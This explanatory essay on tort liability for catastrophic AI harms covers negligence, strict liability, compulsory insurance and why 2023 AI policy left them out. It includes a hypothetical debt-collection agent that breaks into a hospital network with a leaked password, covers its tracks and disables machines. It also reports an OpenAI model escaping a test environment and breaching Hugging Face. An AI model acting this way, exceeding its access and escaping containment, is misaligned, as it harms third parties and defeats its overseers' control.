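# Liability for catastrophic AI harms and its absence from the AI policy measures of 2023

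## Background: tort law and the AI policy of 2023

Liability rules for catastrophic AI harms determine who pays when an advanced AI system injures people or destroys property on a large scale. In 2023 governments adopted their first measures aimed at frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, but almost none of those measures made developers pay for damage their systems might cause. Three provisions in particular were missing: strict liability, under which a developer pays however careful it was; compulsory insurance, so that money is available to pay claims; and punitive damages for harms that came close to being far worse. How surprising their absence is depends on how much existing law already covered.

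### How a tort suit works

A tort is a wrong, outside contract and criminal law, for which the injured person (the plaintiff) can sue the person responsible (the defendant) for money. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives car accidents, medical malpractice and a punch in the face as examples in an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

Suppose a company develops an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. A debt-collection firm buys access to it and tells it to recover unpaid invoices from a hospital. When its emails get no reply, the agent finds an employee's leaked password and enters the hospital's network to look for payment records. While covering its tracks, it overwrites the software on several hundred machines, which no longer start. The hospital postpones operations for a week and spends $4 million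 on replacements. Nobody at the developer or the collection firm wanted the damage, and the hospital has no contract with the developer.

The hospital's most likely claim is negligence, under which the developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff must ordinarily prove a duty, a breach of that duty, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. The causal link includes a requirement that the harm was foreseeable.

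A duty of care is usually easy to establish. Anyone whose activities foreseeably endanger other people's bodies or property owes those people reasonable care, even without a contract. Duty is harder to establish when a third person does the harm. A woman suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

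Most of the dispute would be over breach. A judge decides what the duty is, and a jury normally decides whether the defendant fell short of it. The jury would hear what other AI companies do (tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring, safeguards against misuse), because courts treat a failure to follow industry practice as strong evidence of carelessness. The hospital's lawyers would also want the developer's internal records. In a suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenage ChatGPT user, the complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model ahead of Google. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), takes this and similar allegations as a sign that plaintiffs have ample incentive to look for such evidence.

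Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how broadly a jury may examine a defendant's conduct. In a traffic case, the jury considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed so large a car. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, expects AI cases to be just as narrow, so that a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Ramakrishnan argues that a court can find it careless to release a model at all if nobody could do so without unreasonable risk to others.

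To prove causation, the hospital must first show that its machines would still be running if the developer had taken proper care. It may struggle to get even that far, because its logs contain only a login with a valid password. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) makes the same point about stolen bank credentials, where the victim may never learn that an AI system was involved. If the hospital does trace the agent, the developer and the collection firm will blame each other. Many states deal with that through joint and several liability, which lets the victim recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties and leaves those parties to divide it among themselves.

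The harm must also be of a kind that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. The AI industry's own warnings help the hospital here, because experts have talked for years about agents that break into computer systems. But the novelty of such incidents may help the developer. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, discusses both arguments in connection with misuse by third parties and calls foreseeability "a pliable concept", which seems fair.

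The last element of negligence is damage, which includes the machines the agent broke. Lost revenue without physical damage is much harder to recover, because courts are wary of negligence claims for purely economic losses. If the agent had instead tricked the hospital into paying a false invoice, without breaking anything, the hospital might have no negligence claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan considers this a gap in the law and wants judges to close it.

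All of this assumes a victim who wants to sue, and some do not. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's chief executive did not sue, but asked for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the models had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 29 September that an advocacy group had sued instead. The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. It wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit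 asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

### Other kinds of liability, and what a defendant pays

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, however careful they were. US law classically applies it to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when done with care, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. If courts put frontier AI in that class, the hospital would not need to argue about testing and safeguards, but it would still have to prove causation and damage.

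Under products liability, makers and sellers are liable for harm caused by defective products. The plaintiff has to show that the product was defective when the defendant sold it, but not that the defendant was careless. In practice, the doctrine is strict in some respects and close to negligence in others, and the mix varies from state to state.

Compensatory damages are money meant to cover the victim's loss. For the hospital, that means the $4 million and perhaps the cost of the postponed operations. A patient whose condition worsened during the delay could also claim for pain and suffering. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish or deter especially bad conduct, typically malice or recklessness, so an honest mistake by the developer would not normally lead to any.

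### Compensation and deterrence

The two main purposes of tort law are to compensate injured parties, returning them to roughly the position they were in before the harm, and to deter harm before it happens. Punishment is a lesser third purpose.

The reasoning behind deterrence is economic. When a developer and its customer agree on a price, neither has a financial reason to consider the risk to a hospital outside the deal. Economists call such a risk an externality, and liability turns it into a cost for the developer. Suppose the developer's agents have a 1% chance each year of wrecking equipment at many hospitals at once, with losses of $400 million. The expected loss is $4 million a year. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and halves the chance would prevent $2 million in expected losses, so society would be better off if the developer installed it. But the developer has a financial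 reason to install it only if it expects to pay for the losses, in which case it comes out $1 million a year ahead.

Liability for ordinary accidents can serve both purposes, compensation and deterrence, reasonably well. After a catastrophe, it can compensate for little of the harm, because money cannot bring back the dead, a company cannot pay more than it has, and a sufficiently terrible event may leave no working court to hear claims. Any benefit of liability for harms of that size therefore comes beforehand, through its effect on decisions to build, test and release AI systems.

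Yet deterrence is also weakest for large harms. A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay a damages award in full, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Weil's example is an AI system that kills a million people. The award would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the toll was one million or two. Van der Merwe and colleagues reach the same conclusion, which is one of their main reasons for wanting regulation alongside tort law. Compulsory insurance and punitive damages for near misses are attempts to fix this weakness.

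### The law that already applied

US tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it, one case at a time. They applied the duty of reasonable care to railways and cars without needing a legislature's permission, and they can do the same for AI. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey write that the duty therefore covers AI developers by default, even if no legislature or agency ever writes a rule for them. No federal statute protects software as such. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from liability for what their users post, but, as *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out, it does not protect software in general.

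If an AI agent had disabled a hospital's computers in 2023, the hospital could have sued that year under existing tort law, without any new measure. Van der Merwe and colleagues find it plausible that existing law would make the developer liable in three cases of this type. In the first, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a company releases a model without serious safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a worm.

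In May 2024, there was little if any case law on the makers of general-purpose models, so predictions about their liability could only be plausible. The first large group of suits has since reached the courts, and many concern chatbots and suicide. Ramakrishnan argued in 2026 that negligence was still the only kind of tort liability that clearly applied to AI developers, and that no state court had clearly settled whether software is a product. Case law also develops slowly, because a claim can take years to reach judgment and the great majority of viable claims settle first, leaving no precedent. Each state has its own body of tort law, so an incident that hits hospitals in thirty states could produce suits under many different rules.

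Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported in October that the White House now prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, but that experts say US law may still not cover rogue agents. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law carry weight in court, has a project, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, to draw principles for AI from existing tort doctrine.

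State legislatures can change judge-made tort law fairly freely, while Congress needs a basis in its constitutional powers. Congress has done so before for dangerous technologies. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave civilian nuclear power its own regime, with mandatory insurance and a cap on liability, and a 2005 statute protects gun makers from suits over crimes committed with their guns. In 2023, existing liability law applied to AI in some uncertain way and governments had precedents for changing it, yet hardly any of them clarified, extended or limited it.

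### The policy surge of 2023

Governments were active on AI policy in 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. In July China issued its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, and the G7 governments, through their Hiroshima Process, published guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. On 1 November, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. On 8 December negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member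 states reached political agreement on the AI Act, which became law in 2024.

One explanation for why liability got so little attention in the AI policy of 2023 is that no one had developed a proposal far enough for a government to adopt it. At first sight, the literature gives this some support. Ramakrishnan observes that legal writing on AI liability dealt mostly with narrow systems such as self-driving cars and medical devices, and that tort scholars who wrote about general-purpose models tended to focus on the models' speech, such as defamation. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues still listed strict liability and insurance for frontier developers as subjects for future research.

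The other explanation is that liability was politically unsuited to the governments of 2023, whatever the state of the drafts, perhaps because companies would have fought it or because officials wanted texts that many parties could sign quickly. Weil says politics is the most general reason his approach did not take hold for guns or nuclear power, though he grants that the details differ.

Liability may have been left out of the 2023 measures because the proposals were underdeveloped, because of politics, or both. If the proposals were underdeveloped, officials had few workable ones to reject in 2023, and more complete drafts should have done better in later years. If politics was the obstacle, there should be workable drafts that officials saw and dropped, and better drafting should not have helped much.

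## Strict liability compared with negligence and regulation

Both explanations assume that governments would have gained something by adding liability to the measures of 2023. But officials had a sound reason to leave liability alone if negligence law already gave developers good incentives, or if rules set in advance work better than lawsuits. Most of the scholarly debate about this concerns strict liability, which would change existing law more than most other proposals.

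### The argument for strict liability

The argument for strict liability has three premises: courts cannot say what reasonable care is for such a new technology, they rarely consider in negligence suits whether a risky activity should have been carried on at all, and developers know more about the risk than anyone else.

Reasonable care is hard to define because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that courts would find strict liability easier to apply because they would not have to decide what a careful developer does in a highly technical field. Henson (2024) concludes in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that victims should not have to prove negligence, because developers admit they do not know what their technology can do.

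Courts have ways of judging new technologies. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), US courts ask whether a practice is reasonable, not merely whether it is common, so voluntary standards may carry legal weight. One candidate is the AI risk management framework that NIST, the US standards agency, published in January 2023. Judges also do not need to understand the inside of a neural network. Ramakrishnan points out that in suits over car design, they look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the car model's fatality rate.

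The claim that AI is too new for courts to define reasonable care seems overstated. The more serious worry is that they will accept whatever the industry already does. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) answers an opposing argument from novelty by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who thinks it premature to rely on existing tort law while norms for AI are still forming. Novelty gave governments in 2023 a reason to specify the care they expected, or to adopt strict liability, which would have made the question of care irrelevant. It was a weak reason to say nothing, because that left juries to decide what care was reasonable.

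The premise about risky activities comes from economists, who distinguish between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Under negligence, a jury in a traffic case does not ask whether the trip was worth the risk, so a careful truck driver who takes a long route for the scenery pays nothing for the extra danger to pedestrians. Under strict liability, he would pay for any accident he caused, so he would take the long route only if the view was worth more to him than the added risk to others.

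The same reasoning applies to releasing a model. Suppose a release would earn the developer $40 million and, even with due care, would cause $60 million of expected harm to other people. Under negligence, a careful developer pays for none of the harm, so it releases the model and keeps the $40 million, while society as a whole loses $20 million. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay the full $60 million and lose $20 million overall, so it does not release the model.

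The example works only if courts do not treat the release itself as careless, the point on which Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree. Ramakrishnan quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil argues that some failures arise from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, so no court can name a precaution the developer should have taken. He counters with a 2014 ruling by Pennsylvania's highest court that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. California's standard jury instructions tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and do not mention the economists' distinction. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. In the Raine suit, for instance, OpenAI says it tested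 the model thoroughly.

If he is right, a jury could find the $40 million release negligent, and both rules would stop it. But a drug that nobody should take is a much easier case than a model that helps millions of people and harms a few. For such a model, a jury would need good estimates of both the benefit and the harm to see that the harm was larger. Weil's premise probably holds for many releases of that kind.

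The least controversial premise is that developers understand their systems better than any regulator or court does. A developer that sees a cheap way to prevent harm has a reason to use it under strict liability, even if no standard mentions it and no plaintiff would find out, whereas under negligence it gains only from precautions that a court might demand. Weil concludes that only strict liability rewards companies for inventing new safety methods, and writes that van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge this. That stretches what they wrote, because they called the incentive "especially clear" under strict liability but thought that negligence could also push companies beyond what regulation requires.

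Developers know about risks only if they look for them, and any liability gives them a reason not to look. Test results that show a model can do harm help plaintiffs prove causation, and they may also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues suggested strict liability as one possible remedy, since a record of known risks matters less when plaintiffs don't have to prove carelessness. By 2026 Ramakrishnan thought this remedy was partial at best and might make things worse. He imagines a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can run a copy. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can log what people do with it, and victims of a cyberattack can more easily trace the attack to the model. Strict liability therefore gives the developer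 a reason to publish the weights, even though that is riskier, because harm is then harder to trace. Negligence gives it the same reason, but a court might also find that publishing the weights was careless. A government that wanted strict liability in 2023 would have needed to require testing and disclosure as well.

### The test for abnormally dangerous activities

Courts could impose strict liability without any new statute if they classed frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. The American Law Institute has published two versions of the test in its summaries of the law, called Restatements. The Second Restatement lists six factors for a judge to weigh:

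- how high the risk is
- how severe the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its value to the community outweighs its danger

The Third Restatement has only two conditions for treating an activity as abnormally dangerous. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

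Training a frontier model is clearly uncommon, since only a handful of companies do it. For that reason, van der Merwe and colleagues thought that developing and releasing such models could conceivably qualify for strict liability, for example if the models became able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. They also noted that courts are quite hesitant to extend strict liability to new activities. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers soon, which would make it harder each year to show that the activity is uncommon.

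The evidence of risk, however, has grown stronger. In 2023 a plaintiff would have struggled to show that releasing a chatbot created a highly significant risk of physical harm despite reasonable care. In February 2025, Ramakrishnan reports, OpenAI said its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 it said that one of its models could do so.

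Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is also hard to apply to the release of an AI model, because courts apply it to people who use dangerous things and rarely to those who sell them. The Third Restatement's commentary on guns attributes the danger to their improper use, not their sale. An AI developer could make the same argument about its customers, but the comparison is imperfect because a developer that sells access to a model usually keeps running the model itself, while a gunmaker no longer has the gun after selling it.

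Internal testing fits the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities better, because the developer is also the user. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, bases his argument on the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the model with few safeguards, the model breached at least four services in all, and nearly a week passed before OpenAI realised that it was responsible. Porcaro argues that no precaution can fully remove this kind of risk. He concedes that courts have traditionally looked for physical injury or property damage. The data reportedly taken in the July incident were the answers to a test of hacking skill. His facts fit negligence at least as well, because an activity is abnormally dangerous when careful people cannot make it safe, and a test with few safeguards is weak evidence of what careful people could have achieved.

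In 2023, courts were unlikely to impose strict liability on frontier AI developers on their own initiative, so a government that left liability out of its measures was in practice choosing a negligence standard.

### Benefits that the developer cannot capture

In the example above, strict liability stops a release that does more harm than good. If users would also gain $50 million beyond what they pay for the model, the release would be worth $90 million in total against $60 million of expected harm, a net gain to society of $30 million. But the developer would still earn only $40 million and expect to pay $60 million under strict liability, so it would hold back a model worth releasing. Under negligence, it would go ahead with the release.

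This objection is central to Ramakrishnan's 2026 defence of negligence. He compares general-purpose models to computers and the internet, which produced enormous benefits that their makers could not charge for. If developers must pay for all the harm and collect only part of the benefit, they will release too little.

The problem with a general rule of strict liability is clearest when third parties misuse a model. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner could break into a crypto wallet, or speed up email so much that a criminal could send malicious software to many more people. The developer would have to pay in both cases, which Ramakrishnan thinks virtually no court would accept. The developer might also have to pay if a university carelessly retrained the model to diagnose rare diseases and misdiagnosed a patient. A general-purpose model has so many uses that developers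 would struggle to foresee these harms or insure against them. Courts have relied on a similar concern when refusing to hold the manufacturer of a non-defective component liable for defects in someone else's finished product.

Weil had already answered the general objection in 2024. He wrote that if AI produces benefits that developers cannot capture, governments should pay for those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than let developers impose risks on other people. In the example, any subsidy above $20 million would make the release profitable, and the developer would still save money by making the model safer. Elsewhere Weil suggests that customers would cover the cost of liability through higher prices if the benefits of AI exceed its risks. Higher prices would not answer the objection, which concerns benefits that customers will not pay for.

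A subsidy would also have to be narrowly targeted because, as Ramakrishnan points out, developers decide much more than whether to release a model. If a developer must pay whenever someone harms themselves using a chatbot's answer about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine, it will train the chatbot to refuse far too often. A large general subsidy will not change that, because the developer receives it whether or not the chatbot answers. Only a payment for answering that kind of question would help, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will create one. This seems to be the strongest part of his case. He admits that negligence has a milder version of the same fault, since legal costs and mistaken verdicts make careful companies nervous too. His solution is for judges to dismiss weak claims early.

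Legislatures might avoid much of the problem by reserving strict liability for harms from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and applying negligence to harms from ordinary uses such as email and programming lessons. Ramakrishnan objects that nobody can draw the line cleanly. A model that can attack a power grid on its own presumably counts as abnormally dangerous, but he asks whether a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code would also count, or one that finds flaws in simple code. These capabilities differ in how much risk they create, which a negligence court would weigh anyway. A model that finds flaws may also help defenders more than attackers. This makes the line hard to draw, but legislatures can use a rough one. California and New York have since defined catastrophic harms from frontier models to decide what developers must disclose.

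Other scholars also favour mixed rules. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or a special statute depending on the use and the kind of harm. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, sketches a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation that would replace state tort claims for the harms it covers, but he would leave financial and legal AI to existing principles. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) rejects strict liability across the board and favours tailored legislation where catastrophe is possible. If they are right, a general strict-liability clause in 2023 would have been a mistake, though a clause limited to catastrophic harm is easier to defend.

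### Proving carelessness and its effects

Strict liability would spare victims the cost of proving that a developer was careless. Ramakrishnan takes this advantage seriously because victims may struggle to find expert witnesses. Many of the specialists who could testify used to work at the frontier companies or depend on them for access to models.

He would solve the problem within negligence law, through what he calls a behavioural malfunction doctrine. If a plaintiff showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned, the jury could infer negligence without further evidence. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Courts already apply a similar rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that does not normally happen without it. A malfunction might mean behaviour that would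 be a crime if a person did it. The hospital whose computers an AI agent had disabled could get its case to a jury by showing that the agent broke in, without first obtaining the developer's internal records.

Causation is harder to prove, because the plaintiff must also show that proper care would have prevented the harm. If the developer skipped some tests, the plaintiff must show that those tests would have led it to fix or withhold the model. Weil sees this as another reason for strict liability, since AI models are too opaque for anyone to trace such a chain of causation. Ramakrishnan answers that courts routinely relax the requirement. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, judges often presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident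 more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it.

These are plausible predictions about what judges will do, but nobody could have relied on them in 2023. A legislature could have settled who must prove what with a short provision, and van der Merwe and colleagues list burdens of proof among the things legislation could clarify. So even someone persuaded by the case for negligence could have supported this modest liability measure that year.

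### Developers that cannot pay in full

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives judgment-proof developers worse incentives than negligence does. Under strict liability, a developer gains nothing by making a disaster smaller if the damages would still bankrupt it, whereas under negligence, taking more care might save it from paying at all.

He gives an example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets, might cause $200 billion of damage, and can choose among three safety programmes. The first three columns below contain his figures, and the last two follow from them.

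| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected payout under strict liability | Cost under negligence, if courts accept the programme as reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | not applicable |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

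Under strict liability, the developer can never lose more than its $5 billion, so the basic programme costs it least overall and it chooses that one. If negligence applies instead, and courts treat the advanced programme as the minimum of reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million for that programme and owes nothing if disaster strikes. The basic programme would cost it $60 million, including the expected cost of losing a lawsuit, so it chooses the advanced one. Expected harm falls by $1 billion, which supports Ramakrishnan's point.

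But he also writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, though on his own figures the incentive is too small to change the developer's choice. If courts demanded that programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid a total cost of $60 million, so it would keep the basic programme and risk liability. The comprehensive programme would be better for society, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced programme and prevents another $800 million of expected harm.

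Under either rule, a developer that has caused a disaster and expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit may also take larger risks in the meantime, hoping to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying when companies are already racing to build more capable systems.

Weil would add compulsory insurance and punitive damages for near misses, so that developers face the cost while they can still pay it. If those additions work, the insolvency argument against strict liability is much weaker. Without them, neither strict liability nor negligence would have done much in 2023 about the disasters that leaders of AI companies were warning of.

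### Liability and rules set in advance

A government can also regulate developers before any harm occurs. The economist Steven Shavell's 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* sets out four factors for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better when private parties know more about the risk than the regulator does, and it is usually cheaper to administer because courts act only when somebody has suffered harm. Regulation works better when the people who cause harm could not pay for all of it, or when they are likely to escape a lawsuit.

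Developers understand their models better than officials do, which favours liability for AI. Weil adds that a regulator has to estimate the danger before a system has failed, while a jury can learn from a failure that has already happened. But regulation is clearly better for catastrophes in one respect, because it doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay for the harm.

Regulation is also favoured when those who cause harm might escape a lawsuit. Victims may never learn that an AI system was involved, and nobody can sue over some kinds of harm, such as election interference. In a less obvious hypothetical case from Weil, Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI rushes out a product that injures people. Meta has made the injury more likely, but no court would hold it liable.

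The evidence on administrative cost is mixed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) cites estimates that victims receive only about half of what defendants pay in tort litigation, compared with 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Regulators have money problems too. Ball notes that Congress has underfunded the agency that enforces US export controls on AI chips, even though both parties support the controls. Neither problem should decide the choice between liability and regulation when the possible harm runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

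For catastrophic harm, Shavell's factors favour regulation, supported by liability. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung took much the same position in May 2024. They wrote that they would probably prefer regulation if they had to choose, but that tort law could fill the gap until regulation arrived and back it up afterwards. Courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and an industry finds it harder to capture many courts than a single agency. They also worried that the companies most eager to release models would be those that wrongly believed their own models to be the safest. A company that does not expect to cause harm has little fear of lawsuits, so regulators should require everyone to take certain precautions.

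Weil replied in August 2024 that liability should be the main policy, with others filling the gaps. He argued that liability deals directly with the externality because developers pay in proportion to the risk they create. Regulators, he said, would inevitably make some rules too strict and others too lax, and developers who expected to pay for harm would take most of the worthwhile precautions anyway. He added that if companies were overconfident, compulsory insurance would require a more cautious insurer to assess the risk.

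Weil also rejected the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear liability law that van der Merwe and colleagues had mentioned, as a model for AI. A cap on liability may make sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but it weakens deterrence. Engineers also know how to make a reactor safe, while nobody yet knows how to do this for highly capable AI. Weil accepted that liability has limits, since developers might move abroad, governments might take over the most advanced projects, and private companies may be unable to keep out state-backed hackers however much liability they face.

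The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because both wanted legislatures to act. Weil thought judge-made law might develop too slowly, and van der Merwe and colleagues suggested statutes on foreseeability, misuse and developers' duties. Leaving liability out in 2023 was a plain mistake by Weil's reasoning, but van der Merwe and colleagues' reasoning implies that it was reasonable for a government that was enacting binding safety rules. It was much less reasonable in the United States, where the companies' safety commitments were voluntary and tort law was the only general check in place.

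In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, and that the United States should build on tort law instead. By 2026 he had shifted his emphasis, as he thought that such capabilities were emerging and that regulation was urgent. His 2024 argument would have applied even more strongly in 2023, when models were weaker, so by that reasoning 2023 was a good year to improve tort law.

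### Ball's case against tort law as the main framework

The policy analyst Dean Ball accepts that tort law should govern many uses of AI, but he does not think it should be the main way to govern frontier development. His chief concern is liability for what customers do. Telephone companies, electricity suppliers and other providers of what Ball calls platform technologies have broad protection from suits over misuse. If a fraudster cheats thousands of people by telephone, the victims cannot sue the telephone company. Ball expects AI to underlie most economic activity in the same way. He imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it, and asks whether the seller of the water should be liable for everything the drinkers then do with their minds.

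Ball also has practical objections. Plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, ran on models from Alibaba and the US company Anthropic, and Ball thinks that if Manus had caused harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest target for a lawsuit, however little it had contributed. Developers that publish their model weights would face something close to strict liability even under negligence, because a closed competitor can always take more precautions. Judges and juries without expertise would set the first safety standards, in whichever cases happened to reach them. He argues that one bad ruling could set the US industry back by months in its competition with China. He also points to the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and local governments unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at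 all.

The comparison with telephones and electricity is less convincing than the practical objections. Ball himself notes that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country, so their protection came with regulation. US frontier developers faced no comparable regulation in 2023. They can also do more about misuse than an electricity company can, by training models to refuse dangerous requests and watching for suspicious use. Weil similarly contrasts AI with guns, because nobody can build a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are working on safeguards that separate good uses from bad ones. The distinction is weaker for models with published weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

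Ball's objections also do not extend to a model that causes harm on its own. He writes that few people would dispute OpenAI's liability if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers. A similar incident occurred in July 2026.

Ball proposes replacing a system built on lawsuits with one in which governments license private organisations to set safety standards and audit the developers that choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from tort suits over other people's misuse, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The proposal still depends on the threat of lawsuits, since developers who did not fear them would have little reason to join. Ball also concedes in his newsletter post *How Should AI Liability Work* that the advocates of liability "have a point".

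If Ball is right, governments were wise in 2023 not to make developers pay for more kinds of misuse. But US officials said nothing about liability, which left tort law as what he calls the "current default governance mechanism" for frontier AI. He too would have wanted a liability provision, but one that limited lawsuits in return for safety audits.

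## Compulsory liability insurance

Weil proposes compulsory insurance as one remedy for judgment-proof developers. The law would require developers to hold liability cover, or equivalent funds, before carrying on a dangerous activity. They would then pay for the risk each year through their premiums.

### How cover changes a developer's decision

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how limited assets weaken deterrence and how insurance changes that. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and faces a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A precaution that costs $30 million a year and halves the chance would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth taking. But the developer can lose at most its $20 billion, so its expected payout is only $20 million a year. The precaution would reduce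 that payout by $10 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer does not take it.

Suppose the law requires cover for the full $100 billion, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected claims. (Real premiums also include the insurer's expenses and profit.) The premium is $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it. The developer saves $50 million in premiums by spending $30 million on the precaution, so it takes the precaution.

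A smaller policy also has some effect, because the developer's own assets stay at risk for any harm above the cover. The table shows what the developer would save each year by taking the $30 million precaution.

| Required cover | Saving if the premium reflects the precaution | Saving if the premium is the same either way |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $10 million |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
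| $40 billion | $30 million | $10 million |
| $60 billion | $40 million | $10 million |
| $80 billion | $50 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $0 |

With $20 billion of cover, the developer still skips the $30 million precaution, though it would now take an equally effective one costing $15 million. The $30 million precaution pays for itself only when cover exceeds $40 billion. Raising cover from $80 billion to $100 billion has no further effect, because $80 billion of cover and the developer's $20 billion of assets already equal the harm.

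In the last column, the insurer is assumed to be unable to tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, so full cover removes the developer's financial reason to be careful. Shavell proved more generally that compulsory full cover leads to the right amount of care if insurers can observe care, and to no care at all if they cannot. In his example, an electric utility has less reason to train its nuclear plant's operators well if its insurer cannot judge the quality of the training. An AI insurer would have a similar difficulty, because it could easily check that a developer had run a safety test, but not how hard the developer had tried to find a problem.

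A mandate should therefore leave some of the developer's assets exposed. In the example, requiring $80 billion of cover does as much good as requiring $100 billion if the insurer inspects well, and does no harm if it inspects badly.

The developer would not buy such cover voluntarily. Of the $100 million premium for full cover, $80 million would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, a company in this position that cares only about its average profit buys no insurance.

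Insurance also affects whether the developer undertakes the activity at all. If the activity earned $60 million a year, an uninsured developer would go ahead, since it expects to pay out only $20 million. With full cover, its cheapest option is to spend $30 million on the precaution and $50 million on the premium, so it would lose money and would not go ahead.

These figures are based on strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer's premium would mostly reflect the chance that a court would wrongly find it careless, so a mandate would add much less to the developer's incentives.

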